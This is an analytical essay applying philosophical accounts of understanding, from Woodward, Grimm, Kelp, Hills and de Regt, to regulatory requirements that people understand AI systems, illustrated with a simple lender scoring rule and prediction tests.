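# What Philosophical Accounts of Understanding Imply for Requiring Human Understanding of AI

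## What a requirement to understand an AI system asks for

An understanding requirement is a rule or proposal that makes the use of an AI system depend on some person or group understanding something about it. Legislators write such requirements for systems that score borrowers or rank job applicants, campaigners and diplomats want them for weapons, and safety researchers propose them for the most capable models. The common worry is that people who rely on an AI system's output or bear its consequences often cannot say why the system produced it. Modern systems mostly learn their behaviour from data, and nobody writes out the rules they follow. The requirements seldom define understanding, and philosophers have competing accounts of it, so a person might meet a requirement on one account and fail it on another.

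The European Union's AI Act contains two examples. *Article 86* gives people badly affected by certain AI-assisted decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations", but it does not say that they must understand anything as a result. *Article 14* requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The people overseeing such a system must be able "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of it, but the article does not define "properly understand".

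A third demand concerns autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets without further human intervention. The coalition Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty that guarantees "meaningful human control", and in *Our policies* it asks for rules "that system users understand the way the weapons system works". Its *Statement on Box V* (2026), which it delivered to a United Nations expert group in March, refers to users' "functional understanding". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) repeated the call for meaningful human control in November, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026). Its fuller position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), proposes a ban on weapons whose functioning and effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted or explained". The words "functional" and "sufficiently" suggest that partial understanding would be enough,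 but they don't specify how much.

Laws often leave terms undefined, and courts may work out what "properly understand" means case by case, as they have long done with "reasonable care". But a court deciding what is reasonable can look at what careful people in a trade already do, and AI oversight has much less settled practice to draw on. The possible meanings of "understand" can also lead to different answers in the same case. A borrower can find an explanation perfectly clear and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, and what the lender must do next depends on whether she counts as understanding it.

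### A lender's scoring rule

A system small enough to work out by hand makes these differences easier to see. A lender gives each applicant two points for every €10,000 of yearly income and takes away three points for each missed payment. If the applicant is under 25, each missed payment costs six points instead of three. With *I* for income in units of €10,000 and *M* for the number of missed payments:

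- aged 25 or over: score = 2*I* − 3*M*
- under 25: score = 2*I* − 6*M*

The lender approves only applicants who score 4 or more. Ana is 23, earns €40,000 and has one missed payment, so she scores 2 × 4 − 6 = 2, and the lender refuses her. At 25, with the same income and record, she would have scored 2 × 4 − 3 = 5 and got the loan. Under this rule, being young lowers an applicant's score only by increasing the deduction for a missed payment.

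The rule is a useful example because it is easy to follow. If a demand for understanding is unclear even here, the complexity of AI cannot be the reason.

### Understanding and the things people mistake for it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021) points out that a person can know that it is raining just by opening her eyes, while knowing very little about rain. Understanding usually takes more work and involves connections between things. Even understanding a spilled cup of coffee means linking it to something else, such as a knee that jostled the table. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a student who memorises many facts from a textbook but understands very little.

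Ana can end up in that student's position. Suppose the lender writes to her, "We refused your application because of a missed payment." This is true, and she now knows it. She may well infer that anyone with her income and one missed payment gets refused, which is false for anyone aged 25 or over. Some philosophers hold that understanding is a kind of knowledge and others deny it, but both can agree that the one fact in the letter gives Ana very little understanding.

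An explanation is different again, since one person can give it to another who doesn't understand it. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) describes two steps that much of the research on explainable AI assumes. Explanatory information should produce understanding in somebody, and that understanding should help secure something society wants, such as fairness or accountability. Either step can fail, since the lender can send Ana a letter she cannot follow, or one she follows easily but that does nothing for fairness.

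The quality of the explanation also matters. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) distinguishes whether evidence supports an explanation from whether people understand it. A gap in the evidence calls for more investigation. Teaching or practice can help people grasp an explanation, but it cannot supply the missing evidence.

Publishing the numbers inside an AI system does not by itself make anyone understand them. In a neural network, the kind of system behind most current AI, every number and operation can be open to inspection. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) grants that such networks are "fully transparent" in a plain mathematical sense, but still counts them as opaque. It argues that people cannot know which algorithm a network implements because the network develops that algorithm during training. This explains well enough why nobody starts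 out knowing the algorithm, but it leaves open whether somebody could work it out afterwards.

The feeling of understanding is the state hardest to tell from understanding itself. For this reason, the philosopher of science Carl Hempel was wary of tying explanation to understanding. He warned that an answer may give the questioner "a sense of having attained some understanding" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) and still be no use to science, which needs testable claims. Conspiracy theories can also give people this sense. Michael Friedman replied that a psychological element does not make a state merely subjective. Knowledge involves belief, but few conclude from this that knowledge is subjective. Henk de Regt later distinguished the feeling of understanding from genuine understanding, as most of the field now does, and argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient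 for genuine understanding.

Both halves of de Regt's claim apply to the lender example. An auditor might reconstruct the scoring rule correctly and still feel unsure of it. And if the lender told Ana that people on her income are too risky, she might find this explanation entirely satisfying. It would be coherent but wrong, because a 23-year-old on €40,000 with no missed payments scores 8 and gets the loan. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wayne Riggs calls this kind of state "intelligibility" and Stephen Grimm calls it "subjective understanding". It is a grasp of how ideas fit together that does not depend on their being true.

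People are poor judges of whether they understand something. The psychologist Frank Keil found that many people think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle forward, but are badly wrong. In a study that Speith and colleagues cite, Leonid Rozenblit and Keil measured people's understanding of everyday objects by their ability to explain them with diagrams, and found that participants had systematically overrated their own understanding. If an organisation asks its overseers whether they feel they understand an AI system, their answers are therefore weak evidence that they do.

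### One decision or a whole system

Genuine understanding comes in more than one form. Understanding-why concerns a particular thing that happened, such as why a house burned down or why a lender refused one application. Objectual understanding concerns a whole subject or system. The term comes from Jonathan Kvanvig, whose examples include understanding politics or the presidency, and Grimm suggests thinking of the object as a structure whose parts "depend upon one another in various ways". (Kvanvig also lists propositional understanding, as in "John understands that he has a meeting at two", which some philosophers treat as little more than knowledge.)

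Ana wants to understand why the lender refused her. She could do so from the second line of the formula alone, without learning how the lender treats older applicants who have several missed payments. An auditor who understood the whole rule but hadn't opened Ana's file couldn't say why the lender refused her. Speith and colleagues describe similar differences in what people need to understand about hiring software that ranks candidates. A rejected applicant wants to understand one output, the manager who acts on the ranking may need to understand how the system uses information about applicants in general, and a developer who wants to improve the system needs to know how the code does this. They criticize appeals to "sufficient understanding", which they attribute to the draft of Article 14, for not distinguishing between these needs.

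### Kinds of opacity

A system is opaque to a person who does not know, or cannot know, why it produces its outputs. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) separates three sources of opacity. Companies and states deliberately keep systems secret, most people lack the training to read code, and machine learning at scale uses mathematical operations that do not match how people reason, even people with full access and good training. Disclosure addresses secrecy, and education or an expert intermediary addresses missing skills, but none of these does much about the mismatch with human reasoning. A lender's formula would be opaque to Ana if the lender kept it secret, and it might still be opaque if the lender published it only as program code, since she may lack the training to read it. A rule with two short lines cannot be opaque in the third way.

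*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) extends the last kind of opacity from a network's predictions to its training. Designers who can watch the entire learning process may still not understand how the network learns, so restricted access cannot be the only cause of opacity.

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) gives the most exact definition of opacity. He calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time *t* if and only if X does not know at *t* all of the process's epistemically relevant elements. The process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. A system that is opaque to Ana may be clear to its developer, or become clear to Ana next year, but if it is essentially opaque to her, it will remain so unless her nature changes. Humphreys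 thought that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because the calculations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice. He used the term "anthropocentric predicament" for the resulting problem of how people can understand and evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities.

This definition depends heavily on the words "all" and "relevant". Humphreys noted that one mathematician may consider a step essential to a proof's justification while another finds it too trivial to mention. Zednik extended this point in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), arguing that different people need different elements explained. A rule that requires someone to know every relevant element of an essentially opaque process is impossible to meet by definition. But a rule that requires an operator to know when the same system tends to fail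 may be quite easy to meet, because far fewer elements are relevant to that.

### The six parts of a requirement

A usable requirement has to specify who must understand, what they must understand, which mental state counts as understanding, how much of it they need, what they need it for, and what test would show that they have it.

The object of understanding needs the most care, because "the AI" can mean several things. It may be a single decision, the model that made it, the model's limits (the scoring rule ignores savings, for instance), or its purpose, such as whether the lender built it to predict repayment or to raise profit. The object may also be the part of the world that the model describes. An official could fully understand the scoring rule without knowing whether young people with a missed payment default more often, let alone why. John Greco distinguishes the object of understanding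 from its vehicle. A driver who checks the fuel gauge learns about the fuel, and the gauge is only the vehicle. A loan officer uses a score in the same way, to learn about risk. This works as long as the score is reliable. Part of an overseer's job is to find out whether it is, so for the overseer the score itself is the object.

Philosophers disagree about what kind of mental state understanding is. Some say it is knowing what depends on what, others say it is an ability, such as drawing new inferences or handling new cases, and some allow that a person can understand a subject through a theory that is strictly false. Zhu and colleagues define it as "a sufficiently accurate and connected grasp of a subject", and add that what is sufficient varies with the person and the purpose. A materials scientist and a community representative can both understand a new technology well enough for their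 own jobs, though the facts about it are the same for both.

Zhu and colleagues also give the fullest recent list of what the understanding might be for:

- *Reflective agency*: working out what to pursue. Someone who sees what different careers would involve may change her mind about which one she wants.
- *Effective action*: reaching a goal already accepted, which includes finding and repairing faults. An engineer needs to understand why a program fails in order to mend it.
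- *Collective governance*: knowing who has the authority to decide, how they handle trade-offs and who answers for the result.
- *Epistemic value*: understanding for its own sake, as when a person studies an AI-generated proof out of curiosity.

They wrote the paper soon after OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated mathematics in October 2026. It mainly argues that when machines both produce and check results more reliably than people can, the case for understanding as a way to catch errors weakens. The other purposes of understanding remain, because an AI's understanding of a subject does not give people that understanding. The argument is conceptual. The paper works through two invented cases and does not measure anyone's understanding. Its argument also conflicts with the usual view in explainable AI, where, as Speith and colleagues put it, understanding is usually a means to other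 things. Most legal requirements also treat understanding as a means, so their justification depends on whether it achieves the purpose they require it for.

Understanding often delivers only part of what is wanted. Speith and colleagues borrow a distinction between a system's being fair and somebody's being able to tell whether it is fair. Understanding mainly helps with the second. An auditor who finds the clause about under-25s has learned something important about the lender but has not removed the clause.

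Filled in for the lender, the six parts give three quite different requirements:

| Who | Object | Mental state | How much | Purpose | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Her refusal | Understanding-why | Which facts about her counted, and how heavily | Deciding whether to contest it or apply again later | She says correctly whether a 25-year-old with her income and record would get the loan |
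| Loan officer | The rule's limits | Objectual, over a narrow area | Enough to spot applicants whom the rule handles badly | Overriding bad refusals | The officer picks the wrongly scored files out of a mixed pile |
| Auditor | The whole rule | Objectual | Every term, including the age clause | Judging whether the lender treats young borrowers lawfully | The auditor works out scores for new applicants and finds where age enters |

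Zhu and colleagues' list of what to specify also includes a budget, conditions for revising the requirement and the support a person may use. The permitted support belongs with the test, because an officer who can answer only with the manual open may be adequate at a desk but useless in an emergency.

### When a requirement is coherent

In this report, an understanding requirement is coherent if it specifies a definite state, the people it covers can reach that state, someone can check whether they have, and reaching it serves the requirement's stated purpose.

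The requirement "Applicants must understand the decision" is too vague, because two honest officials could read Ana's letter, talk to her, and disagree about whether she understands without either being mistaken. A more exact requirement can be impossible to meet. "The overseer must know every step that led to the output" is definite, and an overseer could meet it in a minute for the lender's rule, but no overseer could meet it for a large neural network. Whether people can meet a requirement depends on who they are, how much time they have, and how often the system changes.

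Checking for understanding requires a test that someone without it would probably fail. A signature under "I have read and understood the above" is not such a test, and neither is a survey on whether the letter was clear. Zhu and colleagues would not accept even a correct answer as sufficient on its own. For example, with the lender's rule, someone who guesses "refused" for every applicant under 25 with a missed payment will be right about Ana but wrong about a 23-year-old who earns €50,000 and has missed one payment, whose score is exactly 4. Exposing the guess takes several well-chosen questions rather than one.

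Better drafting can often fix a requirement that describes the understanding vaguely or lacks a test for it. But it cannot enable people to follow a computation that is beyond human ability, or make understanding useful for a purpose that needs something else. Suppose the lender requires loan officers to master the formula in order to protect applicants from mistakes. Even an officer who understands it perfectly and can compute Ana's score in their head will refuse her if the missed payment on her file belongs to another customer with the same name.

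## Understanding as knowledge of what depends on what

Ana knows that the lender refused her, and she wants to understand why. On a view that goes back to Aristotle, she lacks only knowledge of the cause. Translators usually render Aristotle's word *episteme* as "knowledge", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case for "understanding" as the better translation, since having *episteme* of a thing meant grasping its cause too. *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (Grimm 2006) quotes a modern version from the philosopher of science Peter Lipton, who holds that understanding requires no "super-knowledge", only "more knowledge: knowledge of causes".

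Philosophers of science have mostly accepted that understanding is a kind of knowledge, while epistemologists are divided. Hannon's *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding* lists Grimm, Greco, Christoph Kelp and Kareem Khalifa among the defenders of this view, and Kvanvig, Catherine Elgin, Duncan Pritchard and Alison Hills among its opponents.

Those who hold that understanding is knowledge of causes have to read "causes" broadly. Saint Francis was a good man because he was benevolent, but his benevolence did not cause his goodness in the way a push causes a fall. Xanthippe became a widow because Socrates died, but his death did not cause her widowhood in that way either. Jaegwon Kim therefore proposed dependence as the general notion, with causation as one kind of it. Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, accepts the broader notion and thinks the choice between "cause"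 and "dependence" is only terminological. "Dependence" is the more natural word for the lender's rule, where Ana's score depends arithmetically on her missed payment.

### What-if questions

James Woodward gave a precise account of what it takes to know what an outcome depends on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes his view. An explanation combines a general relationship between some factors and the outcome with the actual values of those factors, so that the outcome follows. It must also show how the outcome would have differed if the factors had taken other values, which Woodward calls answering "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. He has in mind changes like those in a controlled experiment, where someone alters one factor and affects the outcome only through that factor.

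This requirement removes irrelevant facts from explanations. A man who takes birth control pills will not get pregnant, but the pills don't explain why, because he would not have got pregnant without them either.

A relationship can pass Woodward's test without being anything like a law of nature. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, imagine a plant whose height is roughly a fixed multiple of the water it gets plus a fixed multiple of the fertilizer. The formula fails if the gardener gives the plant a whole season's water on the last day. It still explains something about the plant's height, though not very deeply, because it correctly predicts the effects of moderate changes in water or fertilizer.

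The lender wrote to Ana that it had refused her loan because of "a missed payment". If this explanation is true in Woodward's sense, she can infer that she would have got the loan with a clean record. The table lists other questions she might have.

| What if Ana … | Outcome under the rule | Can she tell from the letter? |
|---|---|---|
| had no missed payments? | Score 8, approved | Yes |
| had two missed payments? | Score −4, refused | Only if she assumes that a second one cannot help |
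| were 25, with the same income and record? | Score 5, approved | No |
| were 25, with two missed payments? | Score 2, refused | No |
| earned €45,000? | Score 3, refused | No |
| earned €50,000? | Score 4, approved | No |

The third row matters most to her. She is 23, so if nothing else changes, she can get the loan by waiting two years. She could not have inferred this from the letter.

The lender could also have written, just as truthfully, "We refused you because you are under 25" or "because you earn less than €50,000". Changing either fact alone would have got her the loan. So a lender that must give a true reason can still choose the least embarrassing one.

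Hitchcock and Woodward's account of explanatory depth shows what is wrong with the letter. Galileo's law of falling bodies relates the height of a drop to the time it takes, but only near the surface of the Earth. Newton's laws also cover a drop on Mars, because they include the planet's mass and radius as variables, which Galileo's law omits. Hitchcock and Woodward consider this perhaps the most fundamental way for one explanation to be deeper than another. The letter similarly omits Ana's age, even though at her income, age determines whether one missed payment is enough for a refusal.

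### How much understanding is sufficient

If understanding consists of knowledge, people can have more or less of it. Kelp (2017), in *Towards a Knowledge-Based Account of Understanding*, judges how well someone understands a subject by how close she comes to maximal understanding. Someone has maximal understanding if she knows everything about the subject and her knowledge is fully connected, meaning that her beliefs are based on one another in a way that reflects what actually explains or supports what. A person who learned each fact from a different informant and never put them together would fail the second condition.

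On Kelp's account, one person understands a subject better than another if she believes everything the other believes about it, knows everything the other knows and something more, and has made all the same connections. An auditor who knows the whole scoring rule therefore understands it better than Ana does. This condition doesn't settle whether a loan officer who knows only the income points understands the rule better than one who knows only the age clause, since neither officer's knowledge includes the other's. Kelp denies that counting known facts would decide such cases, because understanding can be broad or deep, and he admits that he has no detailed theory of degrees.

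A legal requirement usually needs a threshold more than a ranking, and the account is more useful for setting thresholds. Kelp argues that the threshold depends on the task at hand. Primary school teachers discussing an exam may truthfully say that an eight-year-old understands human evolution, while a committee hiring a biology professor would deny it. On his account, a person understands a subject, by the standards of a given context, if she knows enough to be sufficiently likely to succeed at the tasks that context requires, assuming she has the necessary skills and reasonable conditions.

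Khalifa, in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, takes a similar view of thresholds. His understanding of why his car moves is good enough for driving it around Vermont, but not for repairing it. He adds, however, that a context is too lax to count if its standards fall below the minimum for any understanding at all. A regulator therefore could not make a signature on a form amount to understanding by requiring only the signature.

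On these accounts, the phrase "sufficient understanding" is incomplete, like "long enough", until the task is named. If Ana's task is to decide when to apply again, she must know that she will lose three points for her missed payment instead of six once she turns 25, but she doesn't need to know the rest of the rule. An auditor checking for age discrimination needs to know every term that involves age. The ICRC's phrase "sufficiently understood", which it applies to weapons, would need a similar list of what a weapon's users have to decide.

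Kelp's theory concerns when it is true to *say* that someone understands, and this can vary with the speaker. A clerk who only needs Ana to state the reason for her refusal could truthfully say that she understands it, while a judge hearing her discrimination claim could truthfully say that she doesn't. A statute requiring understanding therefore has to state the task, or both answers would be defensible. And because Kelp sets skills and working conditions aside, an overseer could know enough about a system and still fail at the job through lack of practice or time. The statute would have to require adequate skills and working conditions separately.

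### Being told the cause

Pritchard's best-known example suggests that understanding takes more than knowing the right sentence, so the lender could not supply it just by sending that sentence in a letter. A house burns down, and a child asks the fire chief why. The chief blames faulty wiring and the child believes it, but has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. The child seems to know the cause without understanding why the house burned down. Hills gives a moral example. Someone learns from a reliable authority that eating meat is wrong because of the suffering that modern farming causes, but has no answer when asked about fish, or about animals reared in better conditions.

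More testimony does not always help someone understand. Grimm describes a student who accepts each step of a proof on the teacher's word and still fails to see how the theorem follows.

He replies that a person can know a cause in two ways. They can assent to the sentence "the house burned down because of faulty wiring", or they can grasp how a change in the wiring would have changed what happened to the house. Only the second is enough for understanding. A child who sees that the house would still be standing if the wiring had been sound has some understanding of the fire, and the chief, who knows what about the wiring started it, has a good deal more. Similarly, Grimm thinks he understands why chopping onions makes his eyes water, although a chemist who can name the sulphur compounds understands it better. If any understanding required the chemistry, someone could insist that it also required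 the underlying physics, and then very few people would understand anything.

This is a good reply, though it changes the original view quite a lot. Knowing a cause now has to include being able to work out what would have happened otherwise, which brings the view close to Hills's account of understanding as an ability. The reply also separates two things a law might require, that a lender state the true cause and that the borrower grasp it. Ana can accept the cause her lender states, but whether she grasps it depends partly on what she already knows. When someone arrives late and says "traffic", the listener understands at once, because everyone knows how traffic delays people. Few borrowers know as much about credit scoring. Greco (2018), in *Education and the Transmission of Understanding*, finds a similar difficulty in education. If understanding is systematic knowledge of causes, it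 is hard to explain how teachers could pass it on.

### Being right by luck

The other main objection concerns people who grasp the connections but were lucky to get them right. Kvanvig imagines a reader who learns from a history book why the Comanches dominated the southern plains of North America. The book is accurate, but most books on the subject are full of errors, and she had no reason to prefer this one. She can answer any question about the Comanches correctly. Kvanvig concludes that she understands their dominance but does not know the facts about it, since she could easily have believed something false. If he is right, understanding cannot be a kind of knowledge.

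In his 2006 reply, Grimm distinguishes a bad source from a bad environment. If the book's author made up claims that happened to be true, the reader gains neither knowledge nor understanding. If the author was a careful expert and only the neighbouring books are bad, the reader may well gain both. To support this, Grimm borrows a case from John Hawthorne in which six children each pick a book at random and look up the capital of Austria. Only one book gives "Vienna". People tend to say that the child who picked that book knows the capital, despite the luck involved. Grimm concludes that in each version of the Comanche story, the reader has either both knowledge and understanding or neither.

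Pritchard takes a position between the two. He thinks a person can have understanding, though not knowledge, in a bad environment, and can have neither from a bad source that happens to be right. Grimm later softened his reply, allowing that a person might have lucky knowledge of causes, because we mostly care whether she grasps the causes, however she came to do so. Studies of how people apply the word "understand" in such cases have given mixed results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

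This dispute matters in practice when AI systems write explanations. Suppose the lender has a language model write its refusal letters and gives the model each applicant's file but not the scoring rule. The letters are plausible but mostly wrong. By chance, Ana's contains the correct formula, including the age clause. She has no reason to doubt it, and she can now answer every question in the table. On Kvanvig's account, she understands her refusal. On Pritchard's account and Grimm's 2006 account, she does not, because the letter came from an unreliable source. Kelp describes a similar case in which a sect leader makes up a biological theory to suit his own interests and happens to arrive at exactly the same beliefs as a careful researcher. Kelp thinks the researcher clearly understands the biology better, and he objects that Kvanvig's account implies that both understand it equally well.

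How much this matters depends on what the understanding is for. If Ana only wants to decide when to apply again, the lucky letter serves her as well as an honest one would. A loan officer who uses the same model's explanations to review hundreds of refusals is in a worse position, since most of what the officer comes to believe will be false. Questioning Ana could not reveal the problem, because she would give the same correct answers whichever kind of letter she had received. An inspector would have to compare the model's letters with the scoring rule over many applicants. Even on Kvanvig's view this check is worth making, because a source that is usually wrong will leave most applicants with false beliefs, and he agrees that understanding requires truth. (Elgin disputes this requirement, mainly because scientists seem to understand the world through models that are strictly false.)

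### Applying the four tests

A requirement to know what an output depends on can state definitely what a person must know, but whoever writes it has to list the factors, the range over which they may vary, and the what-if questions the person must be able to answer. Checking whether someone meets the requirement is also fairly easy, provided the examiner asks about new cases and knows the right answers. The examiner can calculate the answers for a lender's formula, and can often find them for an opaque model by changing an input and running the model again.

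This knowledge serves some purposes of the requirement better than others. It helps people act, because those who know what an outcome depends on can see what to change or, in Ana's case, how long to wait. It helps less with judging the decision. Ana could know every word of the age clause and still not know whether it is lawful, though she could hardly challenge the clause without knowing about it.

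The remaining test is whether people can reach the required state. They can for the lender's rule, but it is much harder for a model with even 30 yes-or-no inputs. Changing one input at a time gives 30 what-if questions, changing two at a time gives 435 more, and there are over a billion possible combinations of inputs. Questions about single inputs can also miss how factors work together. For example, Ana's age affects her score only because she has a missed payment, and no one could discover this by changing her age alone. Large neural networks have far more than 30 inputs, and knowing one completely would also mean knowing how its internal parts produce each output. No person could know all of that, so a requirement of "full understanding" would fail this test.

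Critics of Woodward's account have pointed out that if an explanation is better the more what-if questions it answers, the most detailed explanation always seems to be the best. For a neural network, that would be something like a list of all its numbers and operations, which no overseer could use. Setting the threshold according to the task avoids this problem, because it limits the questions to those the overseer needs to answer.

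An engineer can know that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, and also that this stops being true when the force is too great. Testing can give the overseer of an AI system the first kind of knowledge, about how outputs vary across the kinds of input that people have tried. An overseer who must anticipate failures in unfamiliar situations also needs to know where that pattern stops holding, and tests on familiar inputs may not reveal this.

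## Understanding as the ability to predict, explain and intervene

Grimm replied to the house-fire example that the child must be able to work out what would have happened if the wiring had been sound. Some philosophers conclude that understanding consists of abilities like this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of car mechanics who understand engines. They can make sense of an engine they have never encountered and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others.

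### Three accounts of the ability

Alison Hills has drawn up a detailed list of abilities for understanding-why. Let *p* be a fact that someone wants to understand, such as the lender's refusal of Ana, and let *q* be the reason for it: she is 23, earns €40,000 and has one missed payment. Let *p′* and *q′* be the fact and the reason in a similar case, such as the refusal of a 24-year-old who earns €60,000 and has two missed payments. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the list, someone who understands why *p* can:

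1. follow another person's explanation of why *p*
2. explain why *p* in her own words
3. infer *p*, or that *p* is probable, from *q*
4. infer *p′*, or that *p′* is probable, from *q′*
5. give *q* as the explanation when told that *p*
6. give *q′* as the explanation when told that *p′*

Ana can appear to have the fifth ability by repeating the lender's letter. She will struggle with the fourth and sixth, because the letter doesn't cover age or income. Hills considers all six necessary, though people can have them to different degrees, and she allows that some cases may require further abilities. She says a person with these abilities has the relationship between reason and fact under her control. She thinks learning more facts would not guarantee this control, because someone could know all the extra facts and still lack the good judgment to form new true beliefs from them.

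De Regt's account concerns scientific theories. He calls a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognize its characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations", as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*. A loan officer might understand the scoring rule in this way. She could see, without doing any arithmetic, that a higher income never hurts an applicant and that a missed payment hurts a 20-year-old more than a 40-year-old.

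Whether a theory is intelligible depends partly on the skills of the people using it, and *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003) adds that the standard for intelligibility can change over time. Lord Kelvin thought the test of understanding something in physics was whether we could make a mechanical model of it, but quantum theory later showed that such models do not work for everything. Whether an explanation of an AI system is intelligible also depends partly on the user's skills, so a loan officer may learn nothing from a chart that lets a developer see at a glance how a model will behave.

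In *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013), Daniel Wilkenfeld argues that understanding something, whether in everyday life or in science, means having a mental representation of it that one can manipulate in useful ways. The person must be able to adapt it to a slightly different situation and draw good inferences from the result. If the lender announces that the harsher deduction will now apply only to applicants under 23, an officer who understands the rule can change one number in her head and see that Ana, who is 23, would now score 5 and get the loan.

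All three accounts need some further connection to the truth, because people can fluently manipulate a consistent but false picture of the world. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* raises the similar worry that an invented story that fits the known facts might meet de Regt's requirements that explanations be consistent and fit the observations. Wilkenfeld (2017), in *Muddy understanding*, later treated accuracy and usable ability as separate standards for judging someone's understanding. A test can cover both if the examiner marks the answers against what the system actually does.

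### Six abilities and who needs them

Speith and colleagues apply the ability view of understanding to AI. They draw on philosophy, psychology, education and computer science to sort the relevant abilities into six clusters: recognizing, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing.

*Recognizing* means knowing what a piece of information stands for. The hiring manager has to see that the 10 beside April's name is a rank. This is enough to follow the system's recommendation, and it requires no insight into how the system works. It isn't always easy, though, because some explanation methods produce tables of correlations or images with highlighted regions, which lay people may be unable to read without labels. In most studies, researchers assume this ability and choose participants who already know the format.

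*Assessing* means judging accurately when an output is inadequate or too likely to be inadequate. April needs this ability to decide whether to complain. To test it, Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to choose between classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) that were equally accurate but used different strategies. Because the accuracy figures were the same, participants had to judge the strategies themselves.

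*Predicting* means anticipating what the system will do. A careers consultant who has sent many people to the same company may correctly predict that April will rank well while knowing nothing about the program. Huysmans and colleagues tested prediction by asking people how a model would classify cases they had not seen.

*Intervening* requires reasoning from a desired result back to the changes that would produce it. April might add an influential qualification to her application, while a developer might change the system. Piltaver and colleagues tested this ability with decision trees, which classify a case through a series of questions about it. Participants had to say which features of a case would need to change for the tree to classify it differently.

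*Explaining* also requires being able to put the causes or the workings into words. A manager could partly explain a ranking by pointing to April's education, but a complete explanation would describe every component and how they interact.

*Designing* requires still more, namely the ability to specify which parts a system needs and how they work together to produce acceptable results. Speith and colleagues deny that training a deep neural network is enough for this, because the people who train it do not specify how it works. They know of no experiment that tests designing directly, but they suggest that researchers who have worked out how part of a network operates could try to rebuild that part by setting its connections by hand.

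The abilities are listed roughly from least to most demanding, but someone may have a later one without the earlier ones. A programmer might explain the lender's age clause perfectly and still be unable to judge whether a refusal based on it was acceptable. The lender's staff and customers would therefore need different tests.

| Ability | Who needs it | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing | A new loan officer | Says what a score of 4 means for the applicant |
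| Assessing | An officer who reviews refusals | Finds the refusals that resulted from errors in the records |
| Predicting | A debt adviser who sends clients to the lender | Says which new applicants the lender will approve |
| Intervening | Ana | Names a change that would get her the loan |
| Explaining | An officer who answers complaints | Explains why two applicants who differ only in age got different answers |
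| Designing | A developer | Writes a rule that ignores age and keeps defaults below a set level |

Assessments are harder to mark than predictions, which the examiner can check by running the system. To mark an assessment, the examiner needs an independent way of knowing which refusals were mistaken.

### A prediction test for the lender's rule

Suppose an examiner shows three people eight new applicants. Bea has read only Ana's letter and takes it to mean that the lender refuses anyone with a missed payment and approves everyone else. Carl knows the points for income and missed payments but has never heard of the age clause, so he takes off three points for every missed payment. Dana knows the whole rule.

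| Applicant | Age | Income | Missed payments | Score and outcome | Bea's prediction | Carl's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | €40,000 | 1 | 5, approved | Refused (wrong) | Approved |
| 2 | 22 | €30,000 | 0 | 6, approved | Approved | Approved |
| 3 | 24 | €50,000 | 2 | −2, refused | Refused | Approved (wrong) |
| 4 | 52 | €15,000 | 0 | 3, refused | Approved (wrong) | Refused |
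| 5 | 24 | €40,000 | 1 | 2, refused | Refused | Approved (wrong) |
| 6 | 19 | €60,000 | 1 | 6, approved | Refused (wrong) | Approved |
| 7 | 45 | €50,000 | 2 | 4, approved | Refused (wrong) | Approved |
| 8 | 35 | €30,000 | 1 | 3, refused | Refused | Refused |

Dana gets all eight right. Bea gets four, which is what she could expect from tossing a coin, even though the letter she read was true. Carl gets six, and both of his mistakes concern people under 25.

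Carl's result shows why a pass mark alone is not enough, since he would pass if the examiner required 75 percent. That might be acceptable for an adviser whose clients are all over 40, but an auditor looking for age discrimination would miss it. The examiner can guard against this by including pairs of applicants who differ in a single respect. Applicants 1 and 5 differ only in age, and so do applicants 7 and 3. Anyone who ignores age will give the same answer for both applicants in a pair and get one of them wrong.

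### Feeling able and being able

Asking Bea whether she understands the lender's decisions would be quicker than testing her, but people tend to overrate their own understanding. Rozenblit and Keil called this tendency the illusion of explanatory depth, and reported twelve studies of it in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). In the basic design, participants rated their understanding of devices such as zips and cylinder locks on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked, and rated themselves again. The ratings fell, as many participants found that they could not explain the devices as well as they had expected.

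The illusion was much stronger for explanations than for facts, procedures or stories. Someone who tries to recall a capital city usually notices if she can't, but a vague idea of how a lock works can feel complete until she has to explain it in detail. Rozenblit and Keil also found that the illusion was strongest for things with visible mechanisms. This is a reason for caution about AI systems that display neat explanations beside their outputs, since users may mistake what is on the screen for something they know.

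Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the same effect with AI explanations in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021). They ran a supervised study with 40 people and an online study with 107, none of them technical specialists. Participants saw explanations that divided individual predictions into contributions from the separate inputs, and had to form their own idea of how the model behaved in general. They rated their own understanding lower after the researchers examined this idea. The lender example shows how such explanations can mislead. A statement that Ana's missed payment lowered her score by six points is correct, but a reader could easily assume that a missed payment lowers everyone's score by six.

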